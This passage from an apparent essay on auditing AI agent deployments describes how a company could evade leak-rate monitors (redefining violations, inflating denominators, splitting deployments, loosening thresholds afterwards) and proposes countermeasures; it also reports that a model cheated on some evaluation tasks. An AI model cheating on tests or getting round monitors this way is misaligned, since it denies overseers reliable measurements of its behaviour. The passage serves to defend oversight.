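| Moves attachments to a "pilot": pilot | 8 | 10,000 | 80 | 100 |
| Raises the limit | 12 | 100,000 | 12 | 15 |

The first trick is to redefine what counts as a violation. Some changes are reasonable, because real cases reveal ambiguities that nobody foresaw. To tell whether a change is reasonable, the company should apply both definitions to the same records and publish both results. Reviewers who don't know which policy a case came from, or how close that policy is to the limit, should decide the doubtful cases.

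Evaluators face the same issue when they decide which test runs to exclude. METR (2026), the evaluation organisation, found that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated in some attempts at tasks used to measure how long a job a model can complete. Discarding those attempts left no data for several of the most informative tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR disclosed this and said it didn't consider any of its figures for the model robust. A company that wanted a particular answer could have chosen the exclusion rule that produced it and published only that result.

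The limit on the leak rate should use a denominator that the company can't inflate by itself, such as the number of refund requests from distinct customers. A cap on the total number of leaks gives a second check, since adding status messages doesn't change that total. An auditor can also compare the number of requests with independent records, such as payments.

Splitting a deployment is harder to notice. It can let a high rate pass, as in the table, and hide a pattern from the monitor. If the five leaks in the sequential test had occurred in five separate deployments, no deployment's score would have exceeded 4, and none would have triggered withdrawal. The check is to add up violations across all deployments that share a model or an owner, and to limit the total. Kaptein and colleagues' register would help because it records each agent's owner. Fingerprints alone wouldn't help, because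 changing one word of the instructions produces a new fingerprint.

The most direct way for a company to get a failed policy through is to loosen the threshold after seeing the results. The fingerprint in Duffey's certificate proves which limits the company applied but not when it chose them. The company should therefore deposit the limits, the formula for tail loss and the rules for counting with an outside body before testing begins. It should still be able to change the limits when it learns something new about the harm or the benefits, but loosening one should require a published reason and approval from someone who doesn't profit from the release. The looser limit should apply only to tests that begin after the change, so a policy that has failed must pass on new data.
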